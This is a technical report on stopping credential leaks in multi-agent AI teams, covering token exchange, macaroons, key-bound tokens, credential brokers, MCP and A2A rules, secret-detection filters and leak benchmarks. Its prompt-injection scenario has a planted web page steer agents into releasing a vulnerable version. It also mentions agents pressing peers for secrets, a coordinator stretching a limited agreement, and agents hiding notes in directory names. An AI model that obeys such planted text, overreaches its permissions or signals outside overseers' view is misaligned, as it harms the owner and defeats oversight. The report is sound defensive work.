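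4. The deployer's harness ties this second macaroon to the first, so that a dishonest recipient can't reuse it elsewhere, and presents both to the cloud provider.

The cloud provider can verify the proof even if it has no relationship with the approval service. To cancel the release, the owner tells the approval service to stop issuing proofs. If each proof lasts 60 seconds, the cancellation takes effect within a minute. The cloud provider can also delete the root key, which disables the original macaroon and every macaroon derived from it.

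Speed isn't much of an obstacle. A Python prototype by Birgisson and colleagues took about 55 microseconds to add a restriction and 96 to verify a macaroon. The construction also has good mathematical support from López-Alt's formal study, *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (2013). Birgisson and colleagues credit its proofs with showing that the encryption in these third-party restrictions must also detect tampering.

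Macaroons are harder to adopt. Checking an ordinary macaroon requires the root key, and anyone who has that key can forge macaroons, so only the issuing service can check them. Madden (2024) lists the lack of a standard among the reasons not to use macaroons and calls the best-known software library "quirky". If a cloud provider doesn't support macaroons, an owner can't add macaroon restrictions to its tokens. The owner could still use macaroons within the team by running a gateway that holds the provider's ordinary key and issues and checks the macaroons.

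### Tokens that work only with a private key

A macaroon is still a bearer token, so if the deployer pastes it into a message, the recipient can release version 2.4 until 15:10. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell et al., RFC 9449) describes a standard that prevents this by using a private key to create signatures and a matching public key that lets others check them.

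1. The deployer's harness creates the pair and stores the private key where the model and its scripts can't read it.
2. When the harness requests a token, it includes a signed proof that it has the private key. The authorization server ties the token to the matching public key.
3. For the release of version 2.4, the harness signs a new proof. This contains the type of request, the web address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token.
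4. The cloud provider checks that the signature fits the public key tied to the token and that the details fit the request.

If the deployer now pastes the token into a message, neither the researcher nor a thief can use it without the private key. The same applies to copies in logs and shared memory, so the eight copies of the repository token in the earlier example would have been much less dangerous.

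Those copies might still have posed some risk, because the coder's script printed the whole request, which with DPoP would have included the proof as well as the token. A thief could try to replay the proof while the cloud provider still considered it recent. The proof would work only for the same type of request at the same web address, but it doesn't cover the request's body, which might well contain a version number. The cloud provider can block replays by recording the identifiers of proofs it has already seen, and it can make proofs harder to reuse by requiring each one to include a fresh value that the provider chooses.

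Key binding doesn't help much if an attacker can use the private key where it is stored. Fett and colleagues describe how malicious code in a web page can have the browser sign requests without copying the key. They think there is most likely no feasible defence at this level except keeping such code out. An agent that runs a stranger's script, as some did in AE Studio's experiment, has a similar problem if the script can request signatures from the harness.

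The coordinator can't lend the deployer its key-bound token, since the deployer has a different private key. The mechanism is meant to prevent such sharing, but it also blocks legitimate handovers. Adding token exchange solves this by letting the deployer's harness exchange the owner's approval for a token tied to the deployer's key. Both the authorization server and the cloud provider then need to support DPoP, and the harness has to sign every request.

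### A broker that adds the key

A credential broker holds the deployment key and adds it to approved requests. For the release of version 2.4, the steps would be:

1. The coordinator asks the deployer for the release.
2. The deployer's model calls a tool named "release" with the version number. The call contains no cloud credential.
3. The broker confirms that the call came from the deployer and compares it with the owner's list of approved releases.
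4. The broker adds the deployment key and sends the request to the cloud provider.
5. The broker removes any credential from the response and returns the result to the deployer.

A harness can add a key to requests outside the model's context window, but a script on the same machine may still be able to read the key. The broker, which adds the key to an agent's requests and forwards them to the service, should therefore run on a separate machine, or at least under an account that the agents can't use. If a deployment agent then runs its script in debug mode, the output shows the request as it was sent to the broker, without the deployment key. The broker should also remove the key from the service's replies, because a service might repeat it in an error message.

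The deployer still has to prove its identity to the broker. If it uses a bearer token, anyone who steals that token can order releases without seeing the deployment key. A key-bound token would prevent this, as would having the broker accept calls only from the deployer's machine.

*Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), a post from AGNTCY, a project that develops identity software for agents, describes rules that could be used for the check in the third step. An administrator can allow or deny each tool by name, or require a person's approval. If approval is required, the software sends the person's device a notification that names the calling agent, the agent it is calling and the tool. The software checks the rules at each call, so a rule change can take effect at the next call without waiting for a token to expire.

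Birgisson and colleagues object that passing requests through an intermediary, such as a broker, adds delay, makes the connection less transparent and requires everybody to trust the intermediary. The delay hardly matters for a single release. Trust is a bigger problem, because anyone who breaks into the broker can use every key it holds. The cloud provider's log also records every request under the broker's key, so the owner needs the broker's own log to find out which agent made a request.

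### Why hiding the key doesn't prevent its misuse

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler that had permission to write to a system directory, where it recorded statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and when one user entered the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. The user had no right to change that file and never acquired the compiler's permission, but could still direct how the compiler used that permission.

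The same thing can happen to a deployer whose key is hidden. An attacker might publish a web page claiming that version 2.4 corrupts customer data and that version 2.3 is safe, when version 2.3 actually has a security flaw the attacker can exploit. The researcher reports the claim, the coordinator asks for version 2.3, and the deployer calls its release tool. If the broker checks only that the deployer may release software, it adds the key. No secret appears in any message, so a filter that looks for secrets would find nothing.

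Hardy's remedy is a capability, which combines the name of an object with the right to use it. The compiler wouldn't have used its own right to write to the billing file, so the user would have had to supply one, which the user didn't have. Token exchange can work similarly if the deployer has no release permission of its own and can only use rights derived from the owner's approval. The approval covers version 2.4, so a release of version 2.3 fails however convincing the coordinator's message is. If the deployer also keeps its old token, it may use that instead.

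Removing the old token makes emergencies harder to handle. If version 2.4 fails at night, the deployer can't restore version 2.3 until somebody approves it. The owner could approve a return to the previous version in advance, but this would also permit the release the attacker wants. A reasonable compromise might be to approve only versions without known security flaws in advance, though somebody would then have to keep the list of those versions current.

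A version number may also be too loose a restriction. If the coder can replace the file labelled "2.4" after the owner approves it, the deployer will release the replacement with a valid token. The approval should therefore include a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, which changes if anyone alters the file. The fingerprint doesn't help if the approved file already contained malicious code.

*What is the A2A protocol?*, by the software vendor Identra, recommends reviewing authority wherever one agent calls another. In its example, permission to request an assessment shouldn't automatically include permission to change an order. Similarly, the coordinator's permission to message the deployer shouldn't let it trigger everything the deployer can do.

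### What the two main protocols require

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) covers the deployer's connection to its release tool, and the Agent2Agent (A2A) standard covers messages between agents, such as the coordinator's request to the deployer. Both have rules on credentials, but neither fully specifies how one agent obtains a limited right to act for another.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) document *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids a server to pass on the token it received from an agent's software. If the deployer's release tool runs on an MCP server, that server must call the cloud provider with a separate token from the cloud provider's own authorization server. The deployer's token for the tool therefore shouldn't work at the cloud provider. The July 28, 2026 revision of MCP's rules was current in September, according to WorkOS (2026), which sells login software.

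The protocol doesn't specify how the server gets that separate token on a user's behalf. *OAuth in MCP* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, says that companies are improvising and that developers have an open request for MCP to support token exchange. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) lists neither token exchange nor DPoP among its underlying standards. A token that follows the rules should work at only one server, but anyone who copies it can still use it there.

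Authorization is optional in MCP. If an MCP server connects over the web and uses it, the rules include these:

- The server must accept only tokens issued for its own use. This prevents an attacker from using a token stolen from one service at another.
- Access tokens must not appear in the query part of a web address, where a platform such as CoralOS might log them.
- When a server refuses a request because of a missing scope, software acting for a user should request a new token that includes it.

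The last rule gives a blocked agent a legitimate alternative to borrowing a teammate's key. However, the new request also includes the scopes the software requested before, so access can grow over a long session. The owner may want to start each task with a new, narrowly scoped token.

For a tool that runs on the agent's own machine and communicates through standard input and output, MCP recommends taking credentials from the environment instead. Agents' scripts can often read environment variables, so a broker would be safer for the deployment key.

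MCP also forbids servers from using a form to ask users for passwords, API keys or access tokens. The server must instead send the user to a separate web page, because such secrets "must never transit through intermediary systems" such as the agent's software (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An owner could sensibly apply the same rule to messages between agents.

Some MCP servers connect many programs to an outside service under a single fixed identity. An attacker can exploit this to obtain a token without the user's consent, which is called a confused deputy attack. MCP therefore also says that these servers must ask the user to approve each automatically registered program separately.

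In A2A, an agent publishes a card that describes its abilities and the kinds of login it accepts, which can include API keys, OAuth and several other methods. According to DEV Community, a site for software developers, A2A doesn't cover how an agent obtains these credentials.

Version 1.0, released in March 2026, lets an agent pause a task to request authorization. If the deployer lacks permission to release version 2.4, it can mark the task as waiting for authorization, which is much better than asking a teammate for a key. The coordinator then has to obtain the authorization, and it can pause its own task too, so that the request eventually reaches the owner.

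As AGNTCY points out, A2A doesn't define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. Pausing doesn't itself authorise anything, and an agent must not assume that a credential it obtained during a pause also covers later messages. That rule would have helped in Boots's experiment, where the coordinator let a peer extend an earlier, limited agreement beyond its terms.

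Earlier versions of A2A were more permissive about credentials in messages. In 2025, A2A suggested that an agent might pass a newly obtained credential "as data within the A2A message" in some cases. MuleSoft's *A2A In-Task Authorization Code Policy*, written for version 0.3.0, looks for a second access token in the message body. If the receiving harness gives that body to the model, the token enters the context window and probably the session log. AGNTCY recommends sending sensitive credentials by a separate route. An owner who uses an older product should check how it sends them.

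A2A messages also have no standard field for the requested operation. The deployer has to infer the coordinator's request to release version 2.4 from ordinary text, so a separate program has little to check at that point. AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the coordinator declares the operation. The declaration could only narrow what the coordinator was already allowed to request, because otherwise an agent could gain access to an operation by declaring it. Until such an extension exists, the owner should place the check where the deployer calls its release tool, since that call names the operation.

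### Turning the owner's wishes into permissions

Under all these mechanisms, somebody has to decide what an agent may do. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a design based on OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related standard for confirming who a user is. It uses one token to identify the user, another to identify the agent, and a third to record that the user has authorised the agent to act within certain limits. For the release, the third token could name the owner, the deployer and version 2.4. A service could then verify the permission without taking the deployer's word for it.

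South and colleagues also propose translating plain-language instructions into precise access rules that people can inspect. An owner might write, "Release only versions that passed every test," and software would turn this into a rule that checks the test results before each release. The owner should read the rule before using it, because the system would enforce a mistaken translation just as reliably.

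The OpenID Foundation's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025, lead editor South) argues that agents should act visibly on a user's behalf instead of impersonating the user. According to the report, existing standards are a workable basis for simple cases within one company, but delegation between agents is harder, especially across companies, because each handover should narrow the permission and preserve the record of who granted it. The example team's single release is close to the simple case, unlike a release by a contractor's agent.

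The foundation also warns of consent fatigue, in which people who get frequent requests approve them without reading them. If the deployer releases software 12 times a day and asks for approval each time, the owner may soon stop checking the requests. The owner could instead set a rule that approves routine releases based on the test results and the file's fingerprint, and personally review only unusual ones. This would save time, but the rule would approve a bad release whenever the tests missed the problem.

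### Choosing between the mechanisms

The table assumes that an attacker has copied a message containing whatever credential the deployer uses for the release of version 2.4.

| Mechanism | What the attacker gains | What revocation achieves | What the service must support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied deployment key | Everything the key permits | Stops every copy, but also every agent that uses the key | Ordinary keys |
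| Token exchange | The one release, until the token expires | Stops the new token if the service checks for revocation, while revoking only the original approval may not | Tokens from a server that offers exchange |
| Macaroon | The one release, until the time limit | Deleting the root key stops all macaroons derived from it | Issuing and checking macaroons |
| Key-bound token | Nothing without the private key, except perhaps a replay of a leaked proof | Stops the deployer's own use, since copies were already useless | Checking a signature on every request |
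| Broker | Nothing, because the message contains no credential | Blocks the deployer's next request without replacing the key | Ordinary keys |

The first two restricted tokens limit the damage more than the word "release" may suggest. If the owner has already approved version 2.4, an attacker who releases it a few minutes early causes little harm. An old permission is more dangerous because the attacker could use it to restore version 2.4 after the owner has replaced it with a safer version. Each permission should therefore expire soon after the release it was meant for.

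A broker is probably the best place for the example team to start, because it works with the cloud provider's existing key. This is a considerable advantage because few of the plugins in Okta's study supported OAuth 2.0. The broker should check each request against an approved version and file fingerprint, since checking only the deployer's identity would not solve the confused deputy problem.

Token exchange is more attractive when the deployer belongs to a contractor. The client can issue a permission for one release and keep a record of the contractor's agent, without sharing its own key or running the contractor's software. Key binding is worth adding if both companies support it, because the client can't check the contractor's logs for copies of the token. Macaroons suit a company that controls the service receiving the requests, particularly if agents hand work on several times and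 calling a central server each time would be slow or unreliable.

AGNTCY gives an example of a token that combines several of these protections. The token names the user and the chain of agents, permits restarting one service, and works only for a particular task and private key. AGNTCY doesn't issue such tokens yet, so an owner who wants all these protections today has to build part of the system.

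A 40-minute release needs only a one-minute token if the cloud provider runs the whole release after a single request. If the deployer has to send requests throughout, its harness must renew the deployer's access. Jones and colleagues expect that a server typically won't issue a refresh token when it exchanges one temporary credential for another, so the owner's original approval has to stay valid long enough for the harness to exchange it again.

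## Finding and removing secrets in messages between agents

A broker keeps the deployment key out of the agents' text, but it can't stop the coder from pasting a password from an old file into a message. For such leaks, the owner can add a filter, a program that searches text for credentials and removes them or blocks the message. How much a filter helps depends on where it runs, how it recognises a secret, and what happens after an alert.

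### Where to put the filter

A filter that acts early prevents more copies.

| Position | What the filter can still prevent | What it acts too late to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Before text enters a context window | The model reading the secret, and every copy that would follow | Copies in the original file or a script's own log |
| While the model generates | The secret appearing in the model's output | Copies in the sender's context window and at the model provider |
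| On the message link | Copies in the receiver's context window and log, and in later messages | Copies in the sender's context window and log |
| Before storage | Copies that later sessions would read | Delivery to agents that already have the message |

*Redacting Personal Data* (2026) describes removing sensitive values at the earliest position, just before the model receives the text. A program replaces them with placeholders, so the real values don't reach the model provider or the logs. The program can restore the real values in the model's answer.

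The form of the placeholder that replaces a secret affects whether agents can still complete their tasks. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) tested a filter that replaces each credential with an invented one in the same format and restores the real value only when the agent runs a tool on its own machine. On 200 tasks with four models, agents succeeded 89.5% to 100% of the time with this filter and 93.5% to 100% with no filter. When a simpler filter used generic labels such as "API_KEY", success fell to 2.5% for every model.

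The tasks were synthetic, and both filters hid file paths as well as credentials. Much of the loss probably came from the missing paths, so removing only credentials would probably cause a smaller loss. Xia and Park also planted 852 credentials in test sessions. A filter with labelled placeholders failed to protect 200 of them, all of which had been split into pieces. Their full system, which keeps track of related pieces, protected all 852.

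A filter on messages between agents has to cover every way an agent can send one. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) tested two models by having one agent press another for a secret for up to 20 rounds. For one of the models, 44% of leaks came in the agent's ordinary closing reply, which a filter on tool calls would not check.

Filtering secrets out of messages before storing them is the easiest option to add, because it doesn't delay their delivery. GitHub automatically masks bearer tokens, database connection strings and several other kinds of credentials in the logs of its automation service.

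### Four ways to recognise a secret

Suppose the team's database password is "autumn-lantern", two ordinary words. For each method, the table gives one credential it should catch and one it would probably miss.

| Method | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Known format | A GitHub token, which starts with a fixed prefix | "autumn-lantern" |
| Randomness | A random 40-character key with no standard format | A random 20-character key |
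| Stored secrets | "autumn-lantern", if the owner has registered it | A token that an agent has just found online |
| Trained classifier | "The database password is autumn-lantern" | "autumn-lantern" alone, as a one-word reply |

Scanning for known key formats works best when the issuer designs its keys to be recognisable. When GitHub introduced its current token format, it expected the prefix alone to reduce false alarms to 0.5%. It also added a six-character checksum at the end, which the scanner can check against the rest of the token. A random string that happens to look like a token will almost certainly fail this check.

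Other patterns are looser and can match text that contains no secret. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) ran a scanner on 292,527 lines of code from four projects and got ten alerts, all false. Six came from a documentation template that showed where to put a username and password. Of the scanners compared, this one had the worst precision on artificial examples but the lowest alert rate on the real code, so an owner should test a filter on the team's own messages before relying on published rankings.

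**Randomness.** A scanner can measure how evenly a string uses its characters with Shannon entropy, in bits per character:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here *p* is the share of the string that each distinct character makes up. The word "password" scores 2.75. Protect AI's *Detecting secrets* gives default limits of 4.5 for Base64 strings, which use letters, digits and a few symbols, and 3.0 for hexadecimal strings, which use only digits and the letters a to f. A string of *n* characters can't score more than log₂ *n*, so a Base64 key needs at least 23 characters to exceed 4.5.

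Lowering the randomness limit at which a scanner flags a string finds more secrets but also produces more false alarms, according to the documentation for the scanner *detect-secrets*. Agents' work is full of harmless random-looking strings. For example, the deployer's release approval contains a file fingerprint, so a filter that blocked every such string could block the release.

A filter can compare each message with a list of the team's actual credentials. This is the most dependable way to catch a password made of ordinary words. GitHub uses this method on logs, searching for exact matches and common encodings, but doesn't guarantee that it will catch every secret, because a program can transform a value in many other ways. Short or common passwords can also make the filter remove harmless text. Spacelift's *Why is part of my logs being unexpectedly redacted or masked?* explains that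 if somebody saves a space as a secret, the filter will remove every space. The owner should replace a short or common password instead of adding it to the list.

The list is a valuable target for attackers. If the team already has a broker, the broker can run the comparison so no second program needs all the keys.

A **trained classifier** uses the surrounding words to judge whether a string is a secret. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, released in April 2026, is a small model that labels text in eight categories, one of which covers passwords and API keys. The owner can run it on their own machine and adjust how readily it flags text. OpenAI warns that it makes more mistakes when context is limited, especially in short texts. The company reports high accuracy on a test of personal data, which is only weak evidence that the model detects API keys well.

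Scanners vary widely in accuracy. Precision is the share of a scanner's alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of real secrets that it finds. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) compared nine tools on public code. The best precision was 75% and the best recall was 88%, but the tool with the best recall had a precision of only 46%. In *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026), the leading scanner reached a precision of 86.3% and a recall of 77.8% on web applications. Neither test used messages between agents.

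### How risk grows over several hand-offs

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *PRISM*, a paper from May 2026, describe how a secret becomes more likely to leak as more agents handle it. If the chances of a leak at successive hand-offs are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, and the hand-offs are independent, the chance of at least one leak is:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If each of 10 hand-offs independently has a 5% chance of leaking a secret, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A filter that halved the chance at each hand-off would reduce this to about 22%.

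Leaks at different hand-offs in a real team are unlikely to be independent. If all the agents use the same model and instructions, they will tend to fail on the same jobs. With ten hand-offs per job and a 5% leak rate at each, the chance of at least one leak in a job could be as low as 5%, if the same jobs leak every time, or as high as 50%, if no job leaks more than once. An owner who knows only the rate per hand-off can't tell where in this range the team falls.

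When one agent repeats a secret, the secret enters the context of later agents and becomes more likely to spread. Tapwal and colleagues argue that this dependence strengthens their conclusion, but it doesn't raise the chance of at least one leak, because the extra copies appear only after the first leak has happened.

Copies of secrets can accumulate quickly as agents pass messages along. In a small part of one experiment, 34 of 78 messages between agents contained a secret. The third agent in the chain received 169 copies from earlier agents, and the fourth received 289.

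### How PRISM works

PRISM watches each agent while its model writes. After every token (a word or part of a word), it combines 16 signals into a risk score between 0 and 1:

r = σ(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆ + b)

Each *f* is a signal and each *w* is its weight, learned from examples. The constant *b* shifts the total, and the function σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1.

PRISM's most distinctive signals come from the model's own predictions. A model writing freely has many plausible next words, but when it copies a key exactly, the next token is almost certain, so the entropy of its predictions falls. PRISM also looks for text shaped like an identifier or credential, repetition, tool use, and a rising risk score. Training gave the most weight to text shaped like an identifier and none to seven of the 16 signals, including all those about the model's internal state and the sources it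 is drawing on.

PRISM lets the token through if its score is below 0.30, masks it if the score is at least 0.30 but below 0.60, and stops the output at 0.60 or above. A final check then compares eight-character pieces of the output with a list of secrets stored only as hashes, scrambled values that the program can compare but not read. The list still needs protection, because a thief could guess short pieces one at a time.

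### What PRISM's benchmark found

Tapwal and colleagues tested PRISM on 2,000 tasks that covered 13 kinds of attack and three levels of pressure. Four small open models worked in sequence as planner, researcher, coder and executor. They shared all their outputs and had access to a simulated payments company's files, which contained 40 secrets. The researchers had trained PRISM on 195 tasks from a simulated healthcare company with different secrets.

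| Defence | Leak rate | Recall | F1 score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| GBT Classifier | 19.2% | 0.520 | 0.684 | 0.379 |
| Span Tagger | 15.0% | 0.562 | 0.719 | 0.996 |
| PRISM | 0.0% | 0.712 | 0.832 | 0.893 |

GBT Classifier and Span Tagger are trained filters that examine finished text, and they were the strongest baselines. The leak rate in this table is the share of tasks whose final output contained a complete secret. The F1 score combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R). The paper reports a precision of 1.000 for every defence, so the differences in F1 come entirely from recall. It defines utility as the share of tasks whose output passed through unchanged.

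PRISM prevented every leak but had a recall of only 0.712, probably because the paper divided the number of prevented leaks by all 2,000 tasks instead of the 1,424 that leaked without a defence. Recall also equals the drop in the leak rate for both trained baselines. If the paper did calculate recall this way, the highest possible recall was 0.712 and the highest possible F1 score was 0.832. With the usual denominator, recall would be 1.00 for PRISM, about 0.79 for Span Tagger and about 0.73 for GBT Classifier, so the ranking would stay the same.

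The utility figure of 89.3%, the share of outputs that passed unchanged, is hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. If 71.2% of tasks leaked without a defence and PRISM removed every leak, at most 28.8% of outputs could have passed unchanged. PRISM's risk score also reached the level for stopping output in 67.9% of tasks. The claim of no false alarms doesn't fit easily with the paper's report that 30.8% of the clean tasks scored above that level. Neither figure is a reliable basis for estimating how much useful work PRISM would interrupt.

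The clearest result is that PRISM had a much lower leak rate than the baselines. But the leak rate covers only final outputs, so it doesn't show whether secrets still passed between agents. In a smaller analysis, PRISM first reacted to the planner in 18 of 25 interventions, although the planner never retrieved a secret. Stopping the planner prevents a leak but may also keep the agents from finishing their task, and the benchmark doesn't measure task completion.

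Finding no leaks in 2,000 tasks doesn't rule out rare failures. If the tasks were independent, a true leak rate of up to about 0.15% would be compatible with that result. The benchmark also doesn't measure how often larger models in real companies would leak secrets. Altering a secret's format cut one scanner's detection rate from 98.6% to 4.1%, while PRISM's never fell below 95.9%, but the tests didn't include attackers who knew how PRISM worked and deliberately manipulated the signals it uses.

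The full version also needs the probabilities that the model assigns to each token, which some commercial services don't provide. A text-only version leaked secrets in 1.4% of cases on a separate set of 200 tasks. This result is probably more relevant for a team that rents its models, though the two sets of tasks aren't directly comparable.

### Why most alerts can be false

PRISM's benchmark contained far more leaks than ordinary work would. Suppose a team sends 100,000 messages, 100 of which contain secrets. Its filter detects 99% of the secrets and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other messages.

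| Message | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a secret | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Contains no secret | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alerts, about 9%, are correct. Catching the one missed secret would barely change that share, but cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would leave about 10 false alarms and make 91% of alerts correct.

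If half the messages contained secrets, 99% of the original filter's alerts would be correct. Scores from balanced tests can therefore be misleading. For example, a model in *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) achieved an F1 score of 0.985 when tested on equal numbers of secrets and harmless strings (1,500 of each).

A further check that uses more context can reduce false alarms. In GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy*, a model examined how the surrounding code used each suspected secret, such as whether the program sent it in a login header. This removed 75.76% of a set of alerts that customers had confirmed were false. The same reduction here would leave about 242 false alarms, so 29% of alerts would be correct if the check dismissed no real secrets. GitHub doesn't say how often its check dismissed real ones.

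In Raghav's experiment, a detector read a model's internal activity just before each output and caught 31 of 38 leaks (82%), but only 24% of its alerts were correct. Episodes in which the agent never leaked typically contained 23 outputs, and 59% of these episodes had at least one false alarm. If each output had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the figure would have been about 69%. It was lower because the alarms clustered.

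Stopping the agent every time the detector raised an alarm would have interrupted most of the harmless episodes. A stricter setting would have interrupted about one in twenty of them, but it caught only 26% of the episodes with leaks. The detector also flagged many permitted disclosures. Ordinary string matching would have caught every secret in this experiment, so the experiment did not test whether the detector is better at finding disguised secrets.

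### Blocking, redacting or asking a person

Redaction is usually best when the detected text is almost certainly a secret and the rest of the message is useful. If the coding agent reports a failed request that includes the repository token, the filter can replace the token with "[repository token]" and leave the error readable. A match with a stored secret or a valid checksum is reliable enough for the filter to redact the text automatically.

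Blocking a message makes more sense than removing the secret when the message exists only to transfer a credential, or when the filter can't determine where the secret ends. The filter should also reply with an alternative. For example, if a deployer agent tries to send its key to another agent, the reply could tell the deployer to run the release itself.

A person should decide when the filter is uncertain and a mistake in either direction would be serious, such as when a message to a contractor contains an unfamiliar random string. People can review only a small number of messages this way. At two minutes each, the 1,098 alerts in the example would take almost 37 hours. Basak and colleagues warn of alert fatigue, in which people stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms.

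The reviewer also needs information that the filter didn't have. Raghav found that it didn't help to stop an agent only when a second automatic check of the same text agreed with the first. The owner's list of credentials and the current task would be more useful, and the reviewer can often decide without seeing the whole string. A program can also check whether a key is valid with its supposed issuer, but if the issuer is misidentified, the program sends the key to the wrong company.

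The example team could start by checking every message for stored secrets and known secret formats, and redacting any matches. If a match is uncertain, the harness could log it without delaying messages inside the team, but hold messages to outsiders for the owner to review. The rules could be stricter for outsiders the owner trusts less. Whenever the filter finds a real key, the owner should also find out how the sender got it.

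## Deciding how much contact agents may have

Besides filtering secrets out of agents' messages, the owner can limit which agents may message each other and what the messages may contain. These limits leave fewer ways for a credential to spread, but agents that can't share what they learn may fail at tasks that need more than one agent.

### Five levels of contact

Suppose the deployer's release of version 2.4 of the web application fails with an unfamiliar error. The table shows five levels of contact the owner might allow, with the leaks that remain at each and what the team can no longer do about the error.

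| Level of contact | Leaks that remain | What the team can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| None | Each agent's own searches, logs and files, and anything it writes where another agent reads | Tell the coder about the error, unless the owner passes it on |
| Reports to the coordinator only | Secrets in reports, which the coordinator may repeat to other agents | Let the coder question the deployer directly |
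| Messages in fixed fields | Secrets in any field that accepts free text, and deliberate codes | Describe an error that the fields don't cover |
| Free text among known agents | Any secret in a sender's context window, by accident or on request | Ask an outside agent that has seen the error before |
| Open contact with strangers | All of these, plus deliberate theft and copies that the owner can't trace or erase | Nothing |

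An owner who wants no contact between agents has to separate their storage as well as switch off their messages. The coder writes to the repository and the deployer reads from it, so a key in the code would still reach the deployer. In OpenAI's July incident, agents left messages for one another in the names of directories on a shared server. According to OpenAI, such contact often began when one agent saved a note, usually as a memory aid, and others found it.

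A coordinator can also spread what it receives, as it did with the repository token in the earlier example. It should pass on only what the next agent needs, instead of forwarding whole reports.

Fixed fields help most when each field accepts only a short list of values. If an error field accepts one of 20 codes, each message can carry at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, in that field. A random 40-character Base64 key contains 240 bits, so an agent would need at least 56 messages to send the key this way, which is very unlikely to happen by accident. A 40-character comment field could carry the whole key in one message.

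Some levels restrict which agents may communicate and others restrict what they may send, so the levels aren't a strict scale of risk. Four agents that exchange only error codes may well leak less than four that send long reports to a coordinator. An owner can also combine both kinds of restriction by having every agent report only to the coordinator, in fixed fields.

An agent is known if the owner can identify its operator and hold that operator to an agreement. A known agent may still be a risky recipient, as the example team's researcher is.

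### How team structure affects who receives a secret

*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* tests how the pattern of contact between agents affects where private information goes. The researchers ran each of 485 scenarios from *AgentLeak* with six team structures. The smallest team was a coordinator with one worker. The others added agents that weren't allowed to see the scenario's protected value, such as a diagnosis or an account number. All the agents ran on the open model Qwen3-32B and used LangGraph, a common framework for building teams of agents.

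| Team structure | Agents | Scenarios in which an added agent received the value |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator with one worker | 2 | 0% (no added agents) |
| Coordinator with six workers | 7 | 35.3% |
| Every agent connected to every other | 4 | 45.6% |
| Every agent connected to every other | 7 | 44.1% |
| Every agent connected to every other | 10 | 44.7% |
| Hierarchy with two sub-coordinators | 7 | 49.9% |

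These figures come from runs without an attacker. With an attacker inside the team, the rate for the hierarchy rose only to 52.2%.

The share of scenarios with any unauthorised disclosure hardly changed between structures, staying between 60.6% and 62.8%. The larger teams leaked about as often, but they leaked to more agents. (The paper also reports that the value reached an unauthorised recipient in 84% to 86% of scenarios. That is hard to reconcile with the lower figure, since each of these cases should count as an unauthorised disclosure.)

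Part of the increase follows from the experiment's design. The added agents had no permissions, so anything they received counted against the larger team. Comparing the larger teams with each other is more useful. Teams with a single coordinator exposed the value less often than fully connected teams, and going from four connected agents to ten made no clear difference.

Even that ranking depends on the software. When the researchers repeated the test with another framework, AutoGen, the hierarchy's rate fell from 49.9% to 24.7%, and the fully connected teams became the worst. In AutoGen's hierarchy, an added agent received the value in 34.0% of runs when it was in direct contact with the agent that first had the value, but in only 2.8% when the message had to pass through another agent. In LangGraph the rates were 55.9% and 60.3%, so distance gave no protection. This is probably because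 LangGraph keeps a shared record that later agents can read, while AutoGen's agents have to repeat the value in each message. An owner who restricts messages but leaves a shared memory open to all agents may therefore gain very little.

The choice of model mattered at least as much as the structure. Across the larger teams, the rate was 57% to 66% for GPT-5-mini and 9% to 12% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. In the hierarchy, Gemini forwarded criminal histories 63.6% of the time but structured identifiers, such as account numbers, at most 3.7% of the time. This is mildly encouraging because an API key looks more like an account number than a criminal history, but the scenarios involved mostly personal and business data, and the breakdown covers only one model.

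The experiment also suggests that an owner should restrict conversations in which agents are asked to confirm or restate a particular value. In scripted exchanges of up to 20 turns, agents disclosed the protected value in 25.9% of turns that made such requests, compared with 0.9% to 2.7% of other kinds of turn. If the coder's token needs checking, the harness can compare it with the correct one without either agent repeating it. Limiting the length of conversations would help less, because 60% of first disclosures in the agents' own messages and outputs came by the third turn.

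### Redacting by recipient

The same paper proposes RECONS, a filter that looks for protected values in a message and checks whether the recipient may see them. If not, it replaces each value with an encrypted string of the same format, a pseudonym or a vaguer phrase, and deletes the value if none of these works. In the example team, such a filter could let a customer's address reach the agent handling the customer's order and hide it from the researcher.

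The researchers tested the filter on 405 scenarios that they had not used to develop it.

| Filter | Unauthorised values still exposed | Authorised values kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 0.0% |
| Presidio, a standard privacy filter | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Redaction of everything detected | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |
| RECONS with a fixed list of permitted fields | 29.81% | 100% |

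RECONS exposed about as much as complete redaction and kept far more of what agents were entitled to see. However, only 10 of the 405 scenarios contained anything an agent was entitled to see, so the figures for authorised values rest on little evidence. The 0.0% for no filter is also puzzling, because nothing would remove the values without a filter.

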